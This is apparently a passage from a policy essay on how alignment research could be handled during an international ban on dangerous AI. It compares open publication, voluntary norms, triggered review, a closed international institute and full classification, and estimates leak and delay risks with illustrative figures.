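(1 − q)ᵀ

If the ban has a 2% chance of failing each year and open research would finish the theory in 25 years, the ban has a 60% chance of lasting long enough. If secrecy adds ten years, that chance drops to 49%. To offset the delay, secrecy would have to bring the yearly chance of failure below about 1.4%, a cut of more than a quarter. Theory is only one of the things a violator needs, and probably not the scarcest, so withholding it seems unlikely to reduce the total risk that much.

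Controls that added a delay of only two years would have to cut the yearly danger by only about 7% to be worthwhile. These figures are invented, but they suggest that the case for controls depends heavily on how much they slow ordinary research. A rule that delayed a few papers could be worthwhile even if it rarely prevented anything, but that would not be true of a rule that closed the whole field, which would have to prevent a lot.

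### Capability research under another name

If a ban left alignment theory unrestricted, some people would have an incentive to call their capability research alignment theory. A ban would put many AI researchers out of work, and alignment would be the closest lawful field. Governments might pay them to move into it. Scher and colleagues cite the International Science and Technology Center, which countries set up in 1994 to keep Soviet nuclear scientists in peaceful jobs. A similar programme for AI would bring badly needed talent into alignment, along with many people whose main skill is making AI systems more capable.

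Some researchers might deceive officials about the purpose of their work, but many would sincerely believe their own descriptions of it. Almost any advance in understanding agents might help to align them one day, and because most of that benefit lies in the future, a claim that the work will help is hard to disprove. Training on human feedback, which OpenAI presented as alignment research, also made language models much more useful.

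A faster planning algorithm helps a violator just as much when it is published as safety research. Officials would therefore do better to base any exemption on a result's content than on its author's stated purpose. Scher and colleagues propose letting auditors from the United States and China work inside selected organizations, including on projects that are hard to distinguish from Restricted Research. Scher compares these auditors to the full-time inspectors whom the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission has placed at every American nuclear power plant since 1978. An alignment institute could easily qualify for such auditing.

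Open publication makes it easier to detect a prohibited project relabelled as alignment research, because rival governments and competing theorists can read the work and complain. A secret alignment project looks much like a secret project to build a prohibited agent, since both employ experts on agency and refuse to discuss their results. A government that required theorists to work in secret would therefore give violators a good cover story.

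### Five ways to treat theory during a ban

A ban could treat alignment theory in at least five ways. The table shows roughly what each would hold back and its drawbacks.

| Regime | What it would hold back | What it would miss | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open publication | Nothing | Everything useful to violators | Violators can read all of it |
| Voluntary norms | Results whose authors see a danger | Anything one dissenter releases | Careful authors lose credit |
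| Review triggered by stated features | Working algorithms and efficiency gains | Concepts with no obvious use | Delay, and clues about what matters |
| A closed international institute | Most of its members' work | Leaks and work by outsiders | Few people can check the results |
| Full classification | Most lawful research | Secret state research | The open field largely stops |

Under open publication, governments would control chips, training and the building of agents, but not papers. Theory would probably advance fastest this way, and outsiders could check it from the start. Open publication is the best choice if violators rarely use theory or would find it anyway. But nobody can take back a published result if it turns out to be what a violator needed.

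Theorists could adopt a voluntary norm of asking a trusted colleague before they post anything that might help builders. They could start immediately, without a treaty, and would probably catch some obvious mistakes. But the unilateralist's curse would still apply, because any author could ignore the advice and publish. The norm would also put cautious theorists at a disadvantage. Many researchers want recognition, and a theorist who kept a result private could lose the credit to a less cautious one who published it.

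A ban could require authors to submit a paper for review only if it had a listed feature, such as an algorithm that runs on hardware people could obtain, a claimed saving in computation, or a demonstration that an agent performs better. Most papers would appear without review. Such rules would have let through Hutter's definition of AIXI and the paper on logical induction, whose algorithm is far too slow to run. They would have stopped the program that learned to play Pacman. The theorem that capable agents contain world models would have passed, but reviewers would have looked at the method for extracting those models.

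*Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) describes a review process that could be adapted for this purpose. For each restriction, a committee writes down who could misuse the result and how, how likely and how serious the harm would be, and whether editing the paper or limiting access would reduce it. The committee also records how much it will disclose and a date or condition for reviewing the decision. Its members sign a public log under their own names, and others can challenge the decision. These rules would prevent a temporary restriction from quietly becoming permanent. During a ban, however, violators could use an overly detailed log to work out where to look, and the names in it to choose whom to spy on.

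This kind of review would miss a new concept with no visible use, which may be what a violator most needs. It would catch the later step of turning the concept into a method, which reviewers can recognize much more reliably, but a skilled violator might take that step without help. The regime gives up some protection so that theorists can keep sharing the definitions and proofs that a consensus would require.

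Theorists from several countries could work in a closed international institute, sharing everything with each other and nothing with the public. Separate teams could check each other's work, and each member government would have its own experts to consult about ending the ban. This would be much better than having every theorist keep her work secret from everyone else. But any member government could pass the results to its own covert project, and talented people outside the institute would have little to learn from.

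The institute would also have to choose between careful checking and tight secrecy. If each member has a 0.1% chance per year of leaking something, an institute with 20 members has a 33% chance of at least one leak in 20 years. With 200 members, the chance is 98%. Many leaks would be minor, but an institute large enough to find its own mistakes would probably not keep all its secrets for decades.

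Governments could classify all alignment theory, making it secret by law whoever produced it. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025) proposes measures against research that makes AI more capable, and governments might use the same measures to enforce such a law. Officials could ban specific lines of research, track where researchers live and work, and monitor their computers. Developers could also write rules into their AI models against speeding up AI research. If those rules covered alignment, they might stop a theorist from getting a model's help with a proof about agents.

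Classification would hold back more lawful work than any other regime, but it would do little to stop a state that secretly employs its own theorists. In the United States, it would also require a new law, which courts might strike down. Unless governments let a large group of cleared researchers continue, almost nobody would be left to produce the theory that could end the ban.
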